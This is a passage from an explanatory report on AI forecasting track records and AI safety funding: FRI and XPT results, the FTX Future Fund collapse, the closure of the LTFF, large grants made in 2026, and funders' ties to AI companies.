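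The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids this problem by asking the same people again. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 again nine months after their first answer. On the ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, so most people's views changed far less than Metaculus's dates.

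### Forecasts that have come due

The XPT provides the best record of forecasts checked against outcomes. When FRI wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI milestones, and the table shows the average probability each group gave the actual outcome. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

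| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Language models improved faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were more surprised. This affected every row of the table, so the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

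Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters who were too cautious about technology in general would have underestimated this figure.

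Neither group's members individually beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This result gives some support to groups such as Epoch and METR, which start with trends. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the result to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

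A separate survey, run by the website AI Digest, asked people at the start of 2025 to predict AI's progress that year. About half the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research and the rest were on effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Lifland, who helps run the survey, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated* that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than people predicted. This is a counterexample to the common claim that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate real-world effects.

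Lifland also noted that people who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came second and Cotra third, and some readers took this as a reason to trust their views on AGI. Lifland thinks the survey had too few questions to support that conclusion, so he pays attention to both of them almost entirely for other reasons.

### One forecast and its outcome

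LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked the LEAP panel to forecast the best AI score on it. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030.

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, already 19 percentage points above the experts' forecast for 2026. It reached the score they expected for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

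A reader's comment makes the error look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent meant five correct answers. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before.

| | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four best models at the time of the question | 1 of 15 | 7 percent |
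| Those four models combined | 3 of 15 | 20 percent |
| Median expert's forecast for 2026 | About 2 of 15 | 14 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 15 | 33 percent |

Luck can also matter a lot with 15 problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each one would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time. Companies release many models, so the chance that at least one gets such a score is higher. FRI's question counts the best score on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so a chance result can raise the answer but not lower it.

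The experts were clearly wrong about the question FRI asked, but the result is weaker evidence that they misjudged how good AI is at programming. FRI has other evidence for its conclusion, though. In spring 2026 it asked how long METR's 80 percent horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December.

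Together with the XPT results, this makes it likely that FRI's typical expert underestimates progress on benchmarks. It is much less clear that these experts underestimate AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety, and FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, also considers the evidence on those forecasts less clear.

### Why few long-range forecasts have a score

Most of the XPT's questions are about 2030, 2050 or 2100. FRI had hoped that the early results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but forecasters' accuracy on the 38 scored questions barely correlated with how much risk they saw by 2100. Short-range accuracy may be a different skill from long-range accuracy, or three years of questions may not be enough to reveal a connection.

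Even when a question resolves, the result may give little evidence about which group forecasts better. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought this outcome likely. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then put the chance that the superforecasters had the better estimate at about 52 percent.

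AGI can also arrive only once, so its arrival will give each forecaster a single result. People can score a weather forecaster over thousands of days by checking whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

Someone also has to decide whether a forecast event has happened. For its 2026 question on AGI, FRI left that decision to its panel. It defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they did, the median expert's forecast was 2050,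 with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that news stories could easily drop by reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050". Someone who held both median views would see an 80 percent chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050. That person would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

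FRI misdescribed the answers to one question when it launched LEAP. *A major flaw* (2025) points out that the question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. FRI first presented the answers as the chances of each scenario, which is a different quantity. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance might still predict that almost no panelists will choose it, because the other outcomes are more likely. After critics explained the error, FRI corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

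The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. A panelist who expected much less progress had no suitable option, so the answers could make the panel look more confident about AI than it was.

### How forecasts get back to funders

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post gave shorter timelines as the first reason for spending faster. It noted that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, but the author attributed their own change of mind to recent progress, AI agents that write software, the AI companies' revenue and everyday use of the technology. The post doesn't cite a particular survey or model. Forecasting groups may have contributed to that change, since Epoch and METR measure some of this progress, but a reader can't tell how much. The author also thought most of Coefficient's work was worth doing even if transformative AI is a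 long way off.

The same post announced the $68 million renewal for Epoch, which Coefficient's grantmakers Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended. The renewal is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, and works out at about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on data and benchmarks, and start new programmes on the economics of AI.

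The XPT provides a clearer example of a forecast that influenced a funder. Its participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, but thought this progress would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. According to Rosenberg, Open Philanthropy told FRI that these views played a part in its decision to launch a call for better benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament. Later results showed that the participants had underestimated the speed of progress but were right about its direction, which was enough to show that researchers would need new tests. FRI has also done research that Coefficient commissioned to help it choose grants.

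Coefficient's grantmakers often write down the probability that a grant will achieve a particular result, then use the outcome to test and improve their judgement. These forecasts could form an unusually useful record, because many grants have results within a year or two. If Coefficient published them, outsiders could check whether its staff judge some kinds of project better than others.

### Whether funders buy the forecasts they want

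Coefficient spends more on AI when its staff expect transformative AI sooner, and it also funds groups whose work affects those expectations. A sceptic might suspect that it funds forecasts of short timelines to justify expanding its AI programme.

The forecasts are a poor fit for the suspicion that funders want frightening numbers. FRI has received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy, yet its median expert puts AGI at 2050. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was only 0.38 percent. One critic of FRI, who remembered the figure as 1 percent, called even that "ludicrous" and worried that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse.

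The groups also disagree with one another. The default settings of Epoch's model gave 2036, while the AI Futures Project has published some of the shortest timelines in the field. People at the project still doubt parts of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. When a reader offered to bet that the scenario's robot economy would cover less than 20 percent of the oceans by the end of 2032, Lifland agreed that the reader would probably be right, and gave it about a one in three chance of covering that much.

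Coefficient could still be selective about which forecasts it believes. In its September post, it says that people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct", but it doesn't mention FRI's median of 2050, published three months earlier. It is fair to give that median less weight, because the same panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks. But the scored forecasts don't clearly favour short timelines either. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people with short and long timelines did about equally well. A funder persuaded mainly by the events of 2026 may be right, but it is relying more on its own reading of them than on anyone's track record.

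FRI's choice of panelists could also change its results. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in AI companies, policy and other fields predicted the dramatic effects that safety researchers often discuss. He plans to recruit more people who expect such effects, to set up a fairer contest between the two views. This is a sensible way to find out who is right, but if FRI added them to the main panel, its median date could become earlier without anybody changing their mind. Reporting the groups separately would avoid this.

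A better test would be what happens to groups that publish inconvenient results. If FRI's funding fell while groups that forecast shorter timelines received more, the suspicion would be stronger, although the funder might have other reasons, such as the quality of the work.

### The dispute over forecasting money

In 2026 Coefficient planned to give $8 million to $10 million to projects that use AI to make better forecasts or improve people's reasoning. It stopped taking applications on 7 February. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its main AI fund. Coefficient gave no reason in either notice.

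A commenter on Marcus's post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Epoch's renewal alone is worth more than that each year. Coefficient has therefore closed a general forecasting programme while paying much more for data on AI. Another commenter welcomed the change because forecasting projects would now presumably have to compete with other grants under the same criteria.

Marcus published his post after the fund had closed, so it can't have caused the decision. Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and said no forecast had clearly led to a better decision. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. He thought speculative grants make sense only if funders stop when big successes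 fail to appear. In his view, funders kept giving because forecasting is fun and had become part of the community's culture.

A commenter had already made this complaint when Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme. The commenter admitted to having been somewhat addicted to Metaculus and Manifold, and wanted forecasting organisations to try to make money, as a sign that somebody valued their work.

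In his reply, *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg agreed with many of the criticisms but thought the field had done more good than Marcus gave it credit for. He wrote that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, though he couldn't share most of the details. He pointed to the benchmarks call and to citations in the International AI Safety Report and the press. He also argued that funders should compare FRI with think tanks and data providers such as Epoch, whose benefits are similarly hard to measure.

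The benchmarks call is the best of these examples because outsiders can check part of it. The private ones may be just as important, but readers have to trust someone whose organisation needs the money, as Marcus pointed out. FRI shows its confidential case studies to its funders, who can judge them better but have already judged FRI worth supporting.

The $100 million figure is also uncertain. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, objected that it had never received the millions of dollars Marcus mentioned and that most of its income came from clients. Marcus accepted this and promised to correct the post. Another commenter guessed that forecasting received only about $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future, even with METR and *AI 2027* included. That guess looks low beside the $15.9 million from one fund, but the fund also supported work on other subjects.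 Nobody in the debate produced a complete list of grants, and the total depends heavily on whether it includes measurement groups such as Epoch and METR.

People in the discussion also used "forecasting" for different things. Lifland agreed with much of the criticism of projects that collect quick guesses from many people, but was more enthusiastic about scenarios and Open Philanthropy's old timelines reports. The head of the Swift Centre thought funders had wasted most of the money on platforms and research and should have paid people to work directly with decision-makers instead. He said his team was advising a British minister's staff on a central policy.

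An employee of Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made several forecasting grants, took a middle position. He is a superforecaster, but he believed effective altruists thought more highly of forecasting than the evidence justified. He saw little value in making forecasts slightly more precise, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65 percent chance than on a 63 percent one. But he thought it was much too early to call the field a failure. When he investigated a grant to a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to cared less about the final numbers than about the work of producing them, which forced people to ask clear questions and state their disagreements openly.

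Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, FRI reports that on its own test the best systems are probably about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters on each question. This result depends on a statistical extrapolation from older human forecasts, and FRI plans to collect new ones in autumn 2026. Metaculus's team of ten experienced forecasters still beat the software in its spring tournament, which used different questions. If software can soon answer most short-range questions well, funders will have less reason to pay crowds of people to do it. They will still need someone to choose useful questions and persuade officials to use the answers, and Marcus thinks those are the parts that have failed.

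Most of this dispute is about whether forecasts improve decisions, which accuracy scores don't measure. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. A funder could run a small version by giving some of its grantmakers forecasts for a random half of their applications, recording whether the grantmakers changed their recommendations, and checking a few years later which grants had worked better.

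## Before and after sudden changes in funding

Funders often put more money into a subject because it is already growing, which makes it hard to tell how much of the growth they caused. A sudden change in funding can make this easier, especially if its cause had nothing to do with the research. Economists call this a natural experiment. The best example in this field is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022. Since then, Good Ventures has withdrawn from some areas, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has shrunk and closed, and Coefficient Giving has begun making much larger grants. These later changes are weaker natural experiments because people who follow AI closely chose to make them, partly in response to AI's progress.

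### How the Future Fund spent its money

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money for the FTX Foundation, and three colleagues made large contributions. In February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give away as much as $1 billion. It was interested in AI safety, biosecurity, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism.

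The fund wanted to test ways of giving away a lot of money quickly. It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. An open call attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and about 4 percent of them succeeded. The fund's staff also chose some grants themselves. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

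| Who chose | Grants | Total | For AI | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million | 35 percent |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million | 19 percent |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million | 7 percent |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million | 15 percent |

The fund used all three methods in the same few months, with the same donors' money, so faster AI progress can't explain why the regrantors gave a much larger share to AI. The method of choosing grants seems to have affected which subjects got money. But the fund chose the regrantors, perhaps partly for their knowledge of AI, and its staff may have left AI grants to them. The staff's own grants also averaged almost $3 million, which may have been more than most AI safety groups could use at the time.

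In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered large prizes for essays that would change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX failed before the contest ended. The following spring, Open Philanthropy launched a contest on AGI timelines and existential risk, with prizes of up to $50,000.

### The collapse and the rescue

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing. Fortune (2022) reported that the team apologised in an open letter because the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the $132 million the fund had reached by mid-June. The lower figure may exclude money that the fund promised but never paid.

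Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the exchange's collapse it paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. Karnofsky explained that more projects would compete for Open Philanthropy's money, so it would have to fund a smaller percentage of them. He also gave two reasons for being more selective that did not depend on FTX's failure: Meta's share price had fallen and the community was growing.

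Readers disagreed about what Open Philanthropy should do. One argued that it should spend more for about a year, because the projects had lost only their money and somebody had already vetted them. Another replied that FTX's support didn't prove that a project was worth funding, and suggested three-month grants to help people move on to other work.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's grantees, including people who had never received their promised money and people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It warned that it would judge them by the same standard as its other applicants. Other people in the community also tried to help. The related posts listed under Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* include an offer of emergency funding from an organisation called Nonlinear on 13 November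 and a job-matching service on 21 November.

Open Philanthropy's call covered only AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist effective altruism community. By mid-June the Future Fund had spent about $84 million in roughly the same three areas. The other $48 million, over a third of the total, went to subjects such as economic growth, great power relations and better institutions for finding out what is true. Some of these projects might still have fitted the call, but most grantees outside the three areas had to look for money elsewhere, so the rescue probably favoured some of the fund's subjects, including AI safety, over others.

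### A higher standard for everyone

Open Philanthropy then worked out a new standard for grants. Its staff ranked past grants in tiers, including some by FTX's funders. They assumed that 30 to 50 percent of the organization's money would go to longtermist causes and calculated how much they could spend each year if that money had to last 20 to 50 years. They looked at which grants different budgets would have covered, then relied heavily on intuition to choose a cutoff. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, by dollar value, would have clearly met the new standard.

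On 30 January 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* announced that the pause was over. In practice, it had ended about a month earlier.

The LTFF also became stricter, so even an applicant who had never dealt with FTX could lose a grant. Its managers estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. By July 2023 the LTFF had $993,000 in reserves, about one month's spending. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, but both organizations wanted the LTFF to be more independent, so Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

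Other changes make it hard to measure the effect of FTX's collapse on the field as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the release brought many new people and donors to AI safety. SFF gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023. In the two years to 2023, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its staff and nearly doubled its annual giving across all causes, to over $750 million.

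In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main effective altruist funders would give AI safety about 30 percent less that year than in 2022, though critics thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. Open Philanthropy's AI teams were also understaffed, and that September Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. A good project could have gone unfunded because nobody had time to read its proposal. By McAleese's later headcounts, the technical field doubled between 2022 and 2025, even though a major funder collapsed during that period.

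### Money that grantees returned

Some of the Future Fund's grantees lost money they had already received. In a bankruptcy, the people managing the failed company can try to recover past gifts to pay its creditors. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX's lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. The lawyers began with the largest of more than 1,200 donations and decided that the smallest were not worth pursuing, although some people with grants below $50,000 had received letters. The $70 million covers FTX's donations to every cause, so it doesn't show how much AI safety grantees lost.

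How much a grantee suffered depended greatly on whether it had spent the money. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC had spent little of the grant, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs, by 2024.

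Lightcone had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts, including for a renovation. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for help returning the FTX money, but Open Philanthropy refused. SFF gave Lightcone a grant without saying whether the grant was for this purpose.

Some repayments were much larger. Commenters in *habryka's quick takes* discussed a court filing under which Effective Ventures' US charity, which housed several effective altruism projects, would repay about $22.5 million. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reported that FTX's managers also wanted to investigate $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety.

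The time limit for most US claims in the FTX bankruptcy has now passed. A commenter on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* described donating all of their small grant to global poverty charities. A grant record would still list this person as a recipient of research funding.

### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and, by default, not to expand into new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and for failing to anticipate it better. If Good Ventures was giving about $750 million a year, the withdrawal was less than about $38 million a year, much smaller than the funding lost in FTX's collapse.

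The change in Good Ventures' funding could still reveal a lot about how funding affects which subjects get studied, because Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it kept. One possible new area it declined to fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Longview later ran a private fund for the subject, and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, so researchers still had places to apply. But they now had a harder time getting money from the field's main donor than researchers studying, say, interpretability.

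A researcher could estimate the effect of Good Ventures' withdrawal by following grantees in the sub-causes it abandoned and similar grantees in the areas it kept. If the first group moved into the remaining areas, that would be good evidence that the withdrawal changed what people studied. If they kept their subjects but published less, the withdrawal would have mainly reduced the amount of work. Some might also have found other donors and carried on as before.

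### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The LTFF gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but $1.2 million in 2025. According to Manifund, the LTFF went from 100 to 200 grants a year to 20. The drop mattered most to individuals and very new projects, who could apply to it at any time without knowing a funder. BlueDot gave away almost nothing in 2025, but its small grants filled some of the gap in 2026.

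The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure in August 2026. The fund's post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, gives several reasons. Far more funders now make similar grants than when the fund started in 2017, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. They also found it legally difficult to make grants to individuals, companies and policy projects through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The manager who wrote the post had begun to avoid some unusual projects as a result.

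The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed, three times what it gave in 2025, so a shortage of money was probably not the main cause of its decline. The reasons its managers gave suggest a shortage of time and enthusiasm instead. FTX's grantees, by contrast, lost funding even though plenty of people were willing to choose grants.

The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and give about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. They didn't pass on the old name, because they thought the old fund's reputation depended on the people who had chosen its grants. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to ordinary donors, similarly decided that it couldn't use its evaluation of the LTFF to judge whether to trust the new fund. Longview was also closing its public Emerging Challenges Fund, so small donors had to reconsider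 two of their options at once.

The new fund has a narrower purpose than the LTFF, which could support anything that might improve the long-run future. EA Funds will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. In practice, the LTFF had already moved mostly to AI risk, so the new rules reflect its managers' existing preferences more than a sudden change in the research.

### The large grants of 2026

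Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, made its largest AI safety grant, of up to $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base grant equals roughly 20 years of the LTFF's giving at its former rate. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

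Resolution wants to use AI systems to help prove theoretical results about alignment, and to test ideas in experiments that don't require training very large models. It plans to pay well above normal nonprofit and academic salaries. It also has a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere. If it succeeds in hiring, theory will probably become a larger part of a field that has recently been mostly experimental.

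But Resolution also says that theoretical work has become more promising because the best AI systems can now make useful progress on it. Coefficient's money arrived after this change. Some researchers would probably have taken up the subject without the grant, though more slowly and with less computing power.

Redwood Research's case is different, because Coefficient is mostly paying an existing organisation to do more. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Smith reports that Redwood had also received a $36 million grant in November 2025. Redwood developed its approach to controlling untrusted AI before either grant, so the grants can't explain why it chose the subject. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents in July 2026. Demand for this sort of expertise would probably have risen that summer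 even without a new grant to Redwood.

Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is more clearly an attempt to change what people study. Coefficient wants his institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It calls this an initial grant, so the institute may get more. A good measure of success would be how many established mathematicians with no previous interest in AI safety start working on it. Papers by people who were about to start anyway should count for much less.

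All three grants are too recent to judge by their results. Coefficient also made them in the same year it renewed and increased its support for Epoch AI, so even a clear change in the field would be hard to attribute to any one grant.

### Money expected from AI company shareholders

Funders are also planning for donations that haven't been made yet. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that new charitable assets could reach $370 billion, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders. Smith reports that this estimate assumes both companies go public as planned. The actual amount would also depend on share prices and on how much of their wealth the shareholders give.

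If donors spent 10 percent of these assets each year, they would give

$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year.

Berger rounds this to about $40 billion, which is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The estimate covers all causes, including health and poverty. If 5 percent went to AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion a year, about as much as the main private funders together expect to give the field in 2026. One percent would add $370 million. Berger says Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will handle, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own choices.

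Even so, the expected money already affects grants. Coefficient wants organisations to grow now so they can use the money well later. The Transformative AI Fund is acting on the same expectation, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown some success. Growing early is reasonable if hiring takes years and the money arrives. But in 2022 some organisations signed contracts because they believed one donor's fortune was safe, and Lightcone spent most of the next year recovering. A grantee that expands now would be wise to work out which staff and computing contracts it could keep if the share sales were delayed.

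### New subjects or more of the same work

Funding has clearly increased the amount of work at some organisations, and Redwood is the best recent example. The evidence that funding changed what researchers study is weaker but still worth taking seriously. The Future Fund's regrantors favoured AI much more than its staff did, Open Philanthropy's rescue covered only some of the fund's subjects, and Good Ventures stopped funding some areas while expanding its funding of others. These cases show changes in what funders would pay for, but few researchers have checked what the affected people went on to study.

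Simply comparing the field before and after a grant can't settle the question, because AI progress also changed what people wanted to study. Suppose a funder starts supporting a subject, and the number of papers on it rises from 20 to 50 a year. Meanwhile, a similar subject with no new money goes from 20 to 40. The second subject acts as a control group, showing roughly what would have happened without the funder. The estimated effect is

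(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 papers a year.

Without the control group, the funder could claim credit for all 30 extra papers.

Finding a good control group is difficult in such a small field. Researchers can move from the unfunded subject to the funded one, which makes the grant look more effective than it was. In the example, if the researchers who moved would otherwise have written five more papers on their old subject, general growth would have taken both subjects to 45 papers without the grant. Only five of the funded subject's 50 papers would then be due to the grant, and since those five came at the expense of the other subject, the grant would have added no papers overall. Funders also choose subjects that they expect to grow, so the funded subject might have grown faster even without the grant.

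The last problem affects FTX's collapse less than the grants of 2026, because apparent fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange caused the collapse. A researcher could compare grantees the Future Fund had approved at about the same time, some of whom received their money before November 2022 while others were still waiting. ChatGPT and the general growth in AI affected both groups. If the two groups had similar plans in 2022 but were studying different subjects two or three years later, the missing money would be a likely reason.

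This test would have its own problems. Universities may have taken longer than individuals to complete the paperwork, so the unpaid group could contain more academics. Open Philanthropy funded some of the unpaid projects, presumably the ones it liked best, and FTX's lawyers later recovered money from some of the paid projects. The comparison should therefore keep every grantee in their original group, including people who found another funder or left the field. Leaving them out would hide many of the changes the test is meant to find.

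## Disclosures and reporting on ties to AI companies

Several people who fund AI safety research have invested in AI companies, and some AI companies fund the research themselves. Most of these ties are public because those involved disclosed them, sometimes late and under pressure. A disclosure can show that someone had a reason to favour a company, but other evidence is needed to show that the tie changed a finding. Such evidence is rare; an example would be a result that disappears when an unconnected group repeats the test.

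### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations working only on reducing risk.

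Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025.

The advisers' jobs were a clear conflict of interest, and a bigger problem than their living arrangements. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI company, and it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. The advisers were still right that OpenAI would be important.

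The value of the board seat is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. But directors mostly exercise their influence in private, and OpenAI might have made the same decisions anyway.

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical essay from the time, suggested that the deal gave OpenAI an endorsement as well as money, because Open Philanthropy endorsed it as a safety project by accepting the seat. The essay also claimed that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's early grants to CHAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI came to only about $7.3 million. The endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about AI risk, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of OpenAI's other attractions.

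### Anthropic's early investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic's announcement also named Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. The centre is now called Macroscopic. According to Manifund, it makes grants and still invests in companies.

These four investors back five of the 13 funders in Manifund's table: Coefficient Giving, SFF, Lightcone Commons, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences. Together, the five expect to give about $1.23 billion to AI safety in 2026, two-thirds of the total. Some of that money comes from other donors, and the 2021 announcement doesn't show how many shares each investor still owns.

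Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not explain his grantmaking well. It gives him a financial reason to oppose rules that would slow the company down, but his stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors. SFF has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting security inspections between leading AI companies, and Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. He could still profit from a rule that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

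Coefficient hopes to advise some of Anthropic's shareholders on their donations, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the company. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and asked Berger about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it was "definitely not", and that Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could look for bias by comparing how often Coefficient's grantees criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for similar conduct, before and after any Anthropic shareholders start giving through Coefficient.

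### Companies that pay for outside research

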